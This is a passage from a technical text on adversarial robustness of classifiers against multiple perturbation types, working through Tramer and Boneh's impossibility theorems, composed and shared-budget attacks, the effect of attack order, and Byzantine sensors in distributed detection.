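Once the label is fixed, the features are independent of each other. The strong feature $x_0$ equals the label with probability $p_0$, which Tsipras and colleagues suggest thinking of as 0.95. Each of the $d$ weak features is a noisy number whose average is shifted very slightly towards the label. On a road sign, $x_0$ would be one large, clear mark, and the weak features would be a faint tint spread over every pixel.

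If $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, then $\eta=0.02$, and the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of the weak features has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. A classifier that optimally combines both kinds of evidence reaches 99.2% accuracy when nobody attacks.

### What each attacker can destroy

The $\ell_\infty$ attacker, with radius $2\eta=0.04$, can subtract 0.04 from every weak feature of a class $+1$ input, which moves their mean from $0.02$ to $-0.02$. The weak features are then indistinguishable from those of class $-1$. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature $x_0$, because it can only lower it from 1 to 0.96.

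The $\ell_1$ attacker has a radius of 2, which is just enough to turn $x_0=1$ into $x_0=-1$. It can do almost nothing to the weak features, because shifting them all by 0.04 would take a total change of 400. A total change of 2 lowers their sum only from 200 to 198.

So the classifier that outputs the sign of $x_0$ withstands the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, and the one that outputs the sign of the weak features' sum withstands the $\ell_1$ attacker. The table gives the errors for $p_0=0.95$, calculated from the definitions.

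| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attacker | $\ell_1$ attacker | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign of $x_0$ | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| sign of the weak features' sum | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| best linear mix for clean inputs | 0.8% | 90.7% | 12.7% | 51.7% |
| always answer $+1$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Mixing the two kinds of evidence improves clean accuracy but leaves the average error above one half. Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh implies that the average error is also above one half for every other combination.

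### Why no classifier withstands both

**Theorem 1.** For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius $2\eta$ and an $\ell_1$ attacker of radius 2, every classifier has an average error of at least $1/2$ on this task.

The proof follows one particular attack by each attacker.

1. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature and leaves $x_0$ alone. The weak features now have the distribution of the opposite class.
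2. The $\ell_1$ attacker replaces $x_0$ with $-x_0$ and leaves the weak features alone. Now $x_0$ has the distribution of the opposite class.
3. The two attacks on opposite classes produce the same distribution of inputs:

| True class | Attacker | $x_0$ looks like class | Weak features look like class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $\ell_1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
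| $+1$ | $\ell_1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |

4. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ on inputs of the kind in the top two rows, and $b$ the same probability for the bottom two rows. Then

$$\text{accuracy against }\ell_\infty=\tfrac12a+\tfrac12(1-b),\qquad\text{accuracy against }\ell_1=\tfrac12b+\tfrac12(1-a).$$

5. The two accuracies add up to 1, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower them, so the average error is at least one half.

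Always answering $+1$ gives an error of one half, so the bound is exact and the two attacks are mutually exclusive perturbations. The conflict is the same as in the two-point example, but with distributions in place of single points. The separate limits on error are 5% for the $\ell_\infty$ attacker and about 2.3% for the $\ell_1$ attacker. Their sum is far below the joint limit of 50% because the joint limit also includes cross-conflicts.

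The proof does not depend on the values of $p_0$, $\alpha$ and $d$, on the kind of classifier, or on how much training data the defender has. The dimension affects only the radius of the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which would be 0.4 with $d=100$ weak features and 0.004 with a million.

The two attacks in this proof defeat any defence that first detects which attack has occurred and then uses the classifier that withstands it. Each attack, applied to both classes, yields an even mixture of the same two distributions, so no detector can identify the attack better than chance. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) built such a detection-based defence in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, and proved that different attack types leave distinguishable distributions on their toy task.

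### How the second attacker changes the problem

Against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker alone, a classifier can do reasonably well by predicting the sign of $x_0$, which is right 95% of the time. This robustness requires giving up some clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\delta$ against this attacker. For $p_0=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

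This is because the inputs in the top rows of the table also occur naturally. In 5% of clean inputs, $x_0$ is wrong, so it conflicts with the weak features. To get above 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features in some of these cases, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can make ordinary inputs look like them. The factor $p_0/(1-p_0)=19$ is the ratio of ordinary inputs to these rare ones.

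The $\ell_1$ attacker can turn almost any input into one of the rare inputs, so a defender can no longer dismiss them as a 5% loss. When $p_0=1$, the sign of $x_0$ is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, so the one-attacker trade-off disappears, but the two-attacker limit is still one half.

Training against one attacker can therefore produce a classifier that fails against the other. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for $\alpha\ge4$ and $p_0\le0.975$, training a certain linear classifier against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker gives it an accuracy of $p_0$ at every radius below 1. By Theorem 1, its accuracy against the $\ell_1$ attacker is at most $1-p_0$.

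### Other pairs of norms

A linear classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. An $\ell_p$ attacker of radius $\epsilon$ can shift that sum by $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where $\ell_q$ is the dual norm, defined by $1/p+1/q=1$. The norms $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this duality makes an $\ell_\infty$ attacker effective against many weak features, because its tiny changes add up over all the coordinates.

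Tramèr and Boneh extend their analysis to every dual pair with $p<2$. Flipping $x_0$ takes a change of size 2 in any norm. Flipping the weak features takes $2\alpha\,d^{1/p-1/2}$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, which grows with $d$ when $p$ is below 2 and shrinks when it is above 2. In the running example:

| Norm | Change that flips the weak features | Change that flips $x_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 400 | 2 |
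| $\ell_{4/3}$ | 40 | 2 |
| $\ell_2$ | 4 | 2 |
| $\ell_4$ | 0.4 | 2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.04 | 2 |

An $\ell_4$ attacker of radius 0.4 and an $\ell_{4/3}$ attacker of radius 2 are thus also mutually exclusive. The proof works for any two attackers, whether or not their norms are dual, if one can flip the weak features and the other can flip $x_0$, so $\ell_1$ with $\ell_4$ would also work. Work before Tramèr and Boneh had shown similar trade-offs between dual norms for linear classifiers, and between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks for data on two concentric spheres.

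### Small rotations and shifts

Rotating or shifting an image moves pixel values around instead of changing them. To model this, Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a grid and let $x_0$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $1/\alpha$, which is 0.5 here. The weak features all have the same distribution, so shuffling them among themselves doesn't change how much they reveal about $y$. The attack's effect depends only on where $x_0$ goes and which value takes its place. If the attacker can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction, $x_0$ can end up in any of $7\times7=49$ positions. The number of positions, $N$, is the attacker's budget.

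Each attacker is again easy to withstand alone. With $d=10{,}000$, classifying by the sign of $x_0$ gives an error of 2.7% against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker. Ignoring all 49 positions and adding up the other 9,952 features gives an error of 2.3% against the spatial attacker.

**Theorem 2.** Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius $2\eta$ and a spatial attacker with budget $N$, every classifier has an average error of at least $\tfrac12-O(1/\sqrt N)$.

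The earlier argument requires the spatial attacker to make $x_0$ look as if it came from the other class without changing any values. Suppose $x_0$ is close to $+1$. The strong feature of class $-1$ usually lies between $-1.5$ and $-0.5$, and about 11 of the 48 weak features within reach fall in that range by chance. The attacker moves one of them into the place of $x_0$. The old value of $x_0$ lands among weak features with a standard deviation of 1, so a value near $+1$ is not unusual there.

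The hard part is showing that this is almost undetectable statistically. Tramèr and Boneh use an intermediate distribution in which every feature is weak, including the one at position 0. If the attacker swaps $x_0$ with a randomly chosen position among the $N$, the result is within total variation distance $O(1/\sqrt N)$ of this intermediate distribution. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) The same is true if the strong feature came from the opposite class. The attacker can therefore swap once to get close to the intermediate distribution, then run the opposite class's swap in reverse to put a feature at position 0 that looks like that class's strong feature. As before, the two attacks turn opposite classes into nearly the same inputs, so the two accuracies add up to at most $1+O(1/\sqrt N)$.

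An asymptotic bound gives little information about $N=49$, so Tramèr and Boneh estimated the distance from 100,000 simulated samples. For $\alpha=2$ and $d\ge200$, every classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. They call the two attacks nearly mutually exclusive. If the theorem's rate holds here, halving the gap between this bound and 50% would take four times as many positions, which means shifts of about seven pixels.

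### Later proofs about spatial robustness

Theorem 2 concerns the worst rotation or shift, while *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) considers a random one. On the original task, a random rotation around $x_0$ does no harm because it only shuffles the weak features. The paper therefore gives the weak features a pattern in which feature $i$ has mean $2c_iy/\sqrt d$, where the signs $c_i$ come from an error-correcting code whose codewords are rotations of one another. For a suitable $p_0$ close to one half, the best classifier for upright inputs is at least 97% accurate on them and at most 85% accurate on rotated ones.

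They then prove that a classifier with accuracy $1-e$ under random rotations has an accuracy of at most

$$1-\frac{(1-p_0)(1-e)}{p_0}$$

against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius $4/\sqrt d$. How much this rules out depends heavily on $p_0$. For a classifier that is 97% accurate under rotation, the bound is 3% if $p_0=0.5$ but 94.9% if $p_0=0.95$.

This conflict is weaker than the one in Theorem 2. The rotations leave $x_0$ in place, so the sign of $x_0$ has accuracy $p_0$ against both the rotations and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker. No classifier can do better than $p_0$ against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker alone, because that attacker can erase the pattern. The best achievable accuracy is therefore $p_0$ with or without the random rotations. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* has a sharper version of the theorem, which looks strongest when the $\ell_\infty$ error approaches 0 while $p_0$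 approaches one half. No classifier can meet both conditions, because its $\ell_\infty$ error is at least $1 - p_0$.

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, prove that making a linear classifier shift-invariant can shrink the gap it puts between two classes. In their example, one class is an image with a single white dot on grey, and the other is an image with a single black dot on grey. A linear classifier can separate these two images by a gap of at most 2. If it must also give every shifted copy of an image the same label, it can only use the average brightness, and the gap falls to $2/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For a 28 by 28 image, that is about 0.07. They obtain the same linear boundary for an idealised, infinitely wide convolutional network.

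The trade-off comes from the linear boundary, since a non-linear classifier can resist both attacks. For example, it could compare the brightest pixel with the darkest and answer "white" if the brightest is further from grey. Shifting the image doesn't change its answer, and an $\ell_2$ attacker needs a change of 0.71 to fool it, however large the image is. No classifier can do better on this task, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only $\sqrt2$ apart.

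Experiments also suggest that some kinds of spatial robustness increase with $\ell_p$ robustness. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found the usual trade-off for rotations and shifts, but models that were more robust to pixel-wise attacks were also more robust to small local distortions. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that building rotation and scale symmetry into a network improved its accuracy under two standard pixel-wise attacks. They support this theoretically with an estimate of the safe radius, but the estimate is not a certificate.

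### What happens at smaller radii

Theorem 1 uses radii exactly large enough for the two attacks, applied to opposite classes, to produce the same distribution of inputs. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker has a radius of $c\eta$ with $c<2$, it cannot quite make the weak features look like the other class, so the two distributions still differ. Similarly, for two Gaussian classes and a single $\ell_2$ attacker, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the best robust classifier is the one that would be best on clean data if each class mean were closer to the midpoint by the attacker's radius.

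For two attackers the limit is easy to calculate if $x_0$ is always right, so that $p_0=1$. With $d=10{,}000$ and the $\ell_1$ radius still at 2, the lowest average error and the lowest union error are both about $\Phi(-\alpha(1-c/2))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.)

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Lowest joint error for $\alpha=2$ |
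|---|---|
| 0.01 ($0.5\eta$) | 7% |
| 0.02 ($\eta$) | 16% |
| 0.03 ($1.5\eta$) | 31% |
| 0.04 ($2\eta$) | 50% |

At a radius of $\eta$, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can already remove all the information from the weak features, yet the joint error is only 16%. This is possible because the weak features then favor neither class, whereas after an $\ell_1$ attack they still clearly indicate the true class. The classifier can therefore rely on $x_0$ unless the weak features strongly indicate the other class.

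Tramèr and Boneh prove a result of this kind for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $1.5\eta$ and a larger $\ell_1$ radius of 3, with $p_0\approx0.977$. Their classifier is

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\operatorname{sign}(x_0)+\tfrac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_i\Big).$$

Taking the sign of $x_0$ caps the damage that the $\ell_1$ attacker can do, because pushing $x_0$ far below zero is no worse than pushing it just below. They bound the union error by 35%, and with $d=10{,}000$ it comes to about 33%. No linear classifier achieves this. (An attacker who can split its effort between both attacks on the same input forces the error back up to one half, as the next section explains.)

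The result is even more sensitive to the $\ell_1$ radius. Suppose it is 1.95 instead of 2, with $p_0=0.95$ and the $\ell_\infty$ radius back at 0.04. The $\ell_1$ attacker can move $x_0$ from 1 only as far as $-0.95$, while the $\ell_\infty$ attacker always leaves it at least 0.96 from zero. A classifier that uses $x_0$ when it is at least 0.96 from zero, and the weak features otherwise, has a union error of about 7%. Reducing one attacker's radius by 2.5% therefore lowers the joint limit from 50% to at most about 7%. The drop is this abrupt only because $x_0$ takes exactly two values. If $x_0$ were slightly noisy, as in Theorem 2, the limit would fall gradually.

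More generally, resisting weak enough attackers moves a classifier's boundary only slightly. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study two classes and one attacker with a radius $\varepsilon$ in any norm. They prove that a robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$ of the most accurate classifier's boundary, depending on how regular that second boundary is. The result also applies to an $\ell_1$ attacker and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker together, because the smallest convex set that contains both of their balls is itself the ball of some norm. One attacker with that norm can do everything that the two can do separately. A radius of 0.04 is large in the task above, because it equals the distance between the two class means in each weak feature.

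### Whether real data resemble the task

Tramèr and Boneh write that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models may be vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that behave like the weak features, even if better evidence is available in the image.

Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they restricted the input to the well-correlated pixels. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. These experiments involved only an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, so they support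 the account of weak features but do not test whether images also contain strong features that an $\ell_1$ attacker can flip. The distances between CIFAR-10 training images given earlier suggest that such conflicts are rare in that dataset at the usual limits.

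## Attackers who alter the same input in turn

In a simple case, two equally likely examples lie on a line, one of class 0 at position 0 and one of class 1 at position 3. Each of two attackers can shift an example by up to 1. If only one of them acts on each input, the class 0 example stays between −1 and 1 and the class 1 example between 2 and 4. A classifier that outputs class 1 above 1.5 and class 0 otherwise makes no errors against either attacker or their union.

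If both attackers act on the same input, their shifts add up. They can move class 0 inputs to any point from −2 to 2, and class 1 inputs to any point from 1 to 5. Inputs from both classes can be moved to 1.5, so the optimal loss rises from 0 to one half. A classifier can thus have zero loss against the union of the attacks and still fail against their composition.

Composition usually reaches more inputs than the union. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) proves this for additive noise combined with functional changes, such as recolouring a whole image by one rule. But the extra reach is harmful only if it creates conflicts. If class 1 were at position 5 instead of 3, the two classes would stay apart even after both shifts.

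The result also depends on whether each attacker has a full budget or they share one. If they share a budget of 1 and the first shifts the example by $\beta$, the second can shift it by at most $1-\beta$. The total shift is then at most 1, so a classifier can still separate the classes at 0 and 3.

### Attackers who share one budget

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of changes that two attackers can make, and let $\beta S_1$ be the first set with its budget multiplied by $\beta$. For each input, what Tramèr and Boneh call an affine attacker picks a $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and combines a change from $\beta S_1$ with a change from $(1-\beta)S_2$. When $\beta$ is 0 or 1, this is the same as using one of the original attackers, so the affine attacker is at least as strong as their union.

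If two attackers take turns and each uses half its budget, they gain nothing over acting alone when the input is a single number, but they can when it has more coordinates. Suppose the earlier attackers alter three brightness values, with limits of 5 in $\ell_\infty$ and 9 in $\ell_1$. With half its budget, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can add 2.5 to each value, and the $\ell_1$ attacker can then add 4.5 to the third, for a total change of (2.5, 2.5, 7). Neither attacker could make this change alone, because its sum of 12 exceeds the $\ell_1$ limit and its largest entry of 7 exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

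For attackers with norm limits, the conflict tests for the three arrangements are closely related. Two examples that differ by $\delta$ conflict if $\delta$ lies in one of these sets:

| Arrangement | Conflict if $\delta$ lies in |
|---|---|
| union | $2S_1$, $2S_2$ or $S_1+S_2$ |
| shared budget | $2\beta S_1+2(1-\beta)S_2$ for some $\beta$ |
| in turn, full budgets | $2S_1+2S_2$ |

The union's three tests are the cases $\beta=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\beta=\frac12$ of the shared budget. When each attacker has a full budget, the test is the cross-conflict test with both radii doubled. For radii $a$ in $\ell_\infty$ and $b$ in $\ell_1$, it is $\sum_i\max(|\delta_i|-2a,0)\le 2b$. These tests follow from the definitions and can be used directly in the linear program for the optimal loss.

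At the CIFAR-10 limits used earlier, 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 12 in $\ell_1$, two images that conflict under composition are at most about 6.1 apart in $\ell_2$. The average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, so such conflicts are probably still rare. If a third attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5 joins, the bound rises to 9.1 and no longer supports that conclusion.

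### Why mixing norms does not help against a linear classifier

Tramèr and Boneh show in Claim 3 that when a linear classifier $f(x)=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x+b)$ faces two $\ell_p$ attackers, its error against the affine attacker equals its union error for any data distribution.

The effect of an attack on a linear classifier depends only on how far it moves the score $w\cdot x+b$ towards the wrong side. Let $v$ be the furthest that either attacker can move the score alone. The affine attacker changes the input by $\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are changes that the separate attackers could make. This moves the score by a weighted average of the movements that $r_1$ and $r_2$ cause, which are each at most $v$, so the affine attacker cannot move the score by more than $v$ either.

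*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) gives a geometric version of the argument. A linear classifier cuts space into two halves. If both balls around an input lie in the same half, so does their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The affine attacker can reach exactly the points in this hull.

The claim does not extend to attackers with full budgets. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius $a$ and an $\ell_1$ attacker of radius $b$, acting in turn, can move the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by $a\|w\|_1+b\|w\|_\infty$, the sum of their separate effects rather than the larger of the two. The linear classifier in the opening example, with its threshold at 1.5, fails for this reason.

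### A non-linear defence that the affine attacker defeats

For the Gaussian task of the previous section, Tramèr and Boneh describe a non-linear classifier whose union error is at most 35% when the attackers' radii are $1.5\eta$ in $\ell_\infty$ and 3 in $\ell_1$. They prove that no classifier has an error below 50% against the affine attacker with the same radii.

The attacker uses two thirds of its budget for $\ell_\infty$ noise and one third for the $\ell_1$ change, which gives them radii of $\eta$ and 1, respectively. The $\ell_\infty$ noise brings the mean of every weak feature to 0, and the $\ell_1$ change moves the strong feature $x_0$ from 1 or −1 to 0. Every attacked input then has $x_0=0$ and pure noise in all other features, whichever class it came from.

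Neither attacker alone can erase both $x_0$ and the weak features. The $\ell_1$ attacker needs only a third of its budget to erase $x_0$, but the rest is far too little to shift thousands of weak features. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can erase the weak features with two thirds of its budget, but the remaining third is too little to erase $x_0$. The affine attacker can do both because it divides one budget between the two kinds of perturbation. In general, if the $\ell_\infty$ radius is $c\eta$ and the $\ell_1$ radius is $b$, it can erase every feature when $1/c+1/b\le1$.

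When the attackers act in turn, each with a full budget, radii of $\eta$ and 1 are enough. The table gives the lowest error any classifier can reach for $\alpha=2$ and $d=10{,}000$. The first row is a direct calculation for a strong feature that is always right.

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | $\ell_1$ radius | Union | Shared budget | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| $1.5\eta$ | 3 | at most 35% | 50% | 50% |

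In the first row, the $\ell_1$ attacker can push $x_0$ to 0 but not past it. A classifier can therefore use the sign of $x_0$ when $x_0$ is nonzero and otherwise use the weak features, which give the wrong answer 2.3% of the time. This strategy fails when attackers erase both the sign of $x_0$ and the evidence in the weak features on the same input.

### Rotations and shifts mixed with noise

Claim 3 fails if one of the attackers rotates or shifts the image. Theorem 4 of Tramèr and Boneh applies to linear classifiers on the version of the task with a noisy $x_0$, if every feature has a positive weight and $x_0$ has the largest weight. Against these classifiers, the affine attacker causes strictly more errors than the union attacker for any $\ell_\infty$ radius and any spatial budget $N>2$.

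Halving the noise halves its harm to a linear score, but a spatial attack may remain just as harmful with half its budget. If the most damaging position for $x_0$ is the nearest one, the attacker can move it there using little of the total budget and use the rest for noise.

The proof constructs an input where this happens. If one unit of score is the most that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can remove, the input starts 1.1 units on the correct side. Noise alone leaves it 0.1 units on that side. The features are chosen so that the worst move of $x_0$ also removes exactly 1 unit, which again leaves 0.1. With $N=49$, the affine attacker needs only 2/49 of its budget for this move. It uses the rest for noise, which removes another 0.96 units, so the score ends 0.86 units on the wrong side. Nearby inputs behave the same way, so the extra errors have positive probability, though the theorem does not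 give their number.

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against the union and tested each on 1,000 images. Letting the attacker mix $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ changes on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. They take this small drop as a sign that the network is nearly linear close to the data, where a version of Claim 3 still holds.

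### Spatial attacks followed by noise at full strength

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, object that a shared budget restricts the attacker unreasonably. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person with or without faint noise, so they see no reason for rotation to reduce the amount of noise allowed. They let each attack use its full budget.

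They return to the task in which $x_0$ is either 1 or −1 and there are $d$ features. The spatial attacker can swap $x_0$ into any of $N$ positions, including its own, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker then adds noise of radius $2\eta$. They prove that if $p_0\ge\frac12$, $\eta\ge1/\sqrt d$, $d\ge24$ and $N=d/8$, no linear classifier $\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x)$ is more than 50% accurate against the composition, although a linear classifier can exceed 99% on clean inputs.

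The proof works out what the best linear classifier would have to look like:

1. After the noise, every weak feature points slightly towards the wrong class. Any weight on a position that $x_0$ cannot reach therefore only does harm, so the best classifier puts none there.
2. It must put some weight on every position that $x_0$ can reach. Otherwise the attacker would move $x_0$ to a position with zero weight, and only misleading features would count.
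3. These weights must be equal, because the attacker would move $x_0$ to the smallest.

What remains is a plain sum of the $N$ reachable features. Measured towards the correct class, $x_0$ contributes at most $1-2\eta$ after the noise, and each of the other $N-1$ features contributes $-\eta$ on average. The expected sum is

$$(1-2\eta)-(N-1)\eta=1-(N+1)\eta .$$

Once $(N+1)\eta\ge1$, this is zero or negative and the classifier is right at most half the time. In the running example $\eta$ is 0.02, so $N=49$ is enough, and an attacker who can shift the image by three pixels defeats every linear classifier. The theorem's $N$ would be 1,250.

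A sign error in the published proof changes $N+1$ to $N+3$, so the stated condition $d\ge24$ is too weak. At $d=24$, with $\eta=1/\sqrt d$ and an always-correct $x_0$, the sum of the three reachable features is correct about 55% of the time. The argument needs $d\ge47$, which any realistic image satisfies.

Rowe and colleagues also trained networks against different attacks: rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to three pixels, and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies for their strongest robustness setting.

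| Trained against | MNIST, union | MNIST, in turn | CIFAR-10, union | CIFAR-10, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 0.5% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| the union | 91.3% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| the composition | 88.3% | 58.2% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| alternating attacks | 90.3% | 61.7% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

Training against the union of the attacks protected best against that union, but much of the protection disappeared when the attacks were applied in turn. Alternating between noise, spatial attacks and their composition during training worked better than training on the composition alone. These 2022 figures probably overstate the networks' robustness, because the test searched for the worst rotation first and only then for noise. A different rotation might have produced a stronger attack when combined with noise.

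### What is known for non-linear classifiers

Rowe and colleagues suggest that deep enough networks may do better than linear classifiers on their task. If $x_0$ is slightly noisy, as in Theorem 2 of the previous section, the room for improvement is small. Attackers who act in turn can make any change that one of them could make alone, so Theorem 2 already limits every classifier when the $\ell_\infty$ radius is $2\eta$.

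The proof of Theorem 2 also yields a stronger result for attackers who act in turn. After the random swap, every feature looks weak, so the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can subtract $y\eta$ from each and leave almost pure noise for both classes. Every classifier therefore has an error of at least $\frac12-O(1/\sqrt N)$, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker needs only half the radius that the theorem assumes. For $N=49$, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the minimum error is about 42.5% here too.

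*General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies neural networks on real images against some combined transformations, but only those for which applying the transformation twice is equivalent to applying it once with a different setting, as with two changes of brightness. Broader defences are still missing. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that also covers attacks such as stealing a model, lists protection against simultaneous and successive attacks as a critical open problem.

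### Whether the order matters

Two additive changes add up to the same total in either order, as long as no pixel hits the end of its range. Order also doesn't matter in the swap model of rotation, because rearranging the features of an $\ell_\infty$-limited change gives another change within the same limit.

With real image operations, the order of the changes can affect which inputs the attackers can reach. Rotating an image usually involves computing each new pixel as an average of old ones, which can shrink earlier noise but never increase its maximum. Rotating first and adding noise second therefore reaches every input that the reverse order reaches, and usually more. With contrast, neither order is always better for the attackers, because raising contrast by 30% also enlarges any earlier noise by 30%, while lowering it shrinks the noise.

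Hsiung and colleagues compared both orders on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after each sequence of attacks.

| Attack combined with $\ell_\infty$ noise | Noise second | Noise first |
|---|---|---|
| hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
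| rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

In every pair, noise did more damage when it was applied second than when it was applied first. The range of images the attacks can produce cannot alone explain this, since changing the brightness and adding noise give the same result in either order except at the ends of the pixel range. Part of the gap probably comes from the search method, which tunes the attacks one at a time. Noise tuned to the original image may lose some of its effect when the brightness changes afterwards.

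Six attacks can be applied in 720 different orders, so trying them all takes a lot of computation. Hsiung and colleagues instead start from a weighted blend of orders, adjust the weights to increase the classifier's loss, and convert the result into a single order. With five colour and rotation attacks plus $\ell_\infty$ noise on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise was 10.8% with a random order and 3.7% with the order the algorithm chose. For a network trained on composed attacks, the figures were 32.3% and 21.8%. *CARBEN* (2022), a public benchmark for these attacks, lets users rearrange the sequence and see how the prediction changes.

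If the attackers can choose their order, the perturbation set that determines the optimal loss is the union of the composed sets over all orders. Testing only one order can therefore overstate robustness.

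## Attackers who each control part of the input

An attacker who controls one sensor of a car may be able to make it report anything. If the defender knows which sensor it is, the classifier can ignore it, and the optimal loss is the lowest achievable with the other sensors. More often the defender knows roughly how many sensors are compromised but not which ones. The perturbation set then contains every input that attackers could produce by controlling some set of that many sensors. Depending on the sensors and on what the attackers know, a classifier may tolerate the compromise of almost half of its sensors, or of fewer than one in fifty.

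### Hostile sensors that know only their own reading

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) studies a centre that has to decide whether a signal is present. Many sensors each take a measurement and send the centre one bit, 1 for "signal" and 0 for "no signal". The detection rate $p_d$ is the probability that a sensor reads 1 when the signal is present, and the false-alarm rate $p_f$ is the probability that it reads 1 when the signal is absent. The sensors' errors are independent. Each sensor is hostile with probability $\rho$, and the centre knows $\rho$ but not which sensors are hostile.

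In this model a hostile sensor measures as well as an honest one and knows nothing beyond its own reading. It turns a 0 into a 1 with probability $P_{10}$ and a 1 into a 0 with probability $P_{01}$. When the signal is present, the centre receives a 1 from any given sensor with probability

$$\pi_1=\rho\big[P_{10}(1-p_d)+(1-P_{01})p_d\big]+(1-\rho)p_d .$$

When the signal is absent, the probability $\pi_0$ is the same expression with $p_f$ in place of $p_d$. Subtracting gives

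$$\pi_1-\pi_0=(p_d-p_f)\big[1-\rho\,(P_{10}+P_{01})\big].$$

The reports carry no information when this difference is zero, which happens at $\rho=1/(P_{10}+P_{01})$. Neither flipping probability can exceed 1, so the smallest fraction of hostile sensors that achieves this is one half. The centre is then what the paper calls "blind" and can only pick the hypothesis that was more likely beforehand. If the two were equally likely, its optimal loss is one half.

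For example, let $p_d=0.9$ and $p_f=0.1$. If 30% of the sensors are hostile and always flip their bits, the centre receives a 1 with probability 66% when the signal is present and 34% when it is absent. If 50% are hostile, both probabilities are 50%.

The answer is one half regardless of the sensors' accuracy, because a less accurate hostile sensor also misleads less reliably. If an honest sensor is right 51% of the time, an equally accurate hostile one that flips its reading is wrong 51% of the time, and the two cancel out.

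If more than half of the sensors are hostile, they should not flip every reading, because the centre could then reverse all the reports. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* shows that their probabilities of flipping a 0 and of flipping a 1 should add up to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of sensors that are hostile. If 80% are hostile, each could flip 62.5% of its readings. If fewer than half are hostile, always flipping does the most harm in a large network.

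In a small network, the best way to falsify reports can depend on how often the signal is present. Kailkhura and colleagues consider attackers who don't know how the centre combines the reports, and so try to make each report as unreliable as possible. Suppose the signal is present 5% of the time, again with $p_d=0.9$ and $p_f=0.1$. Then 4.5% of all readings are correct detections and 9.5% are false alarms. Turning 1s into 0s would correct more readings than it spoiled, so these attackers should flip only their 0s.

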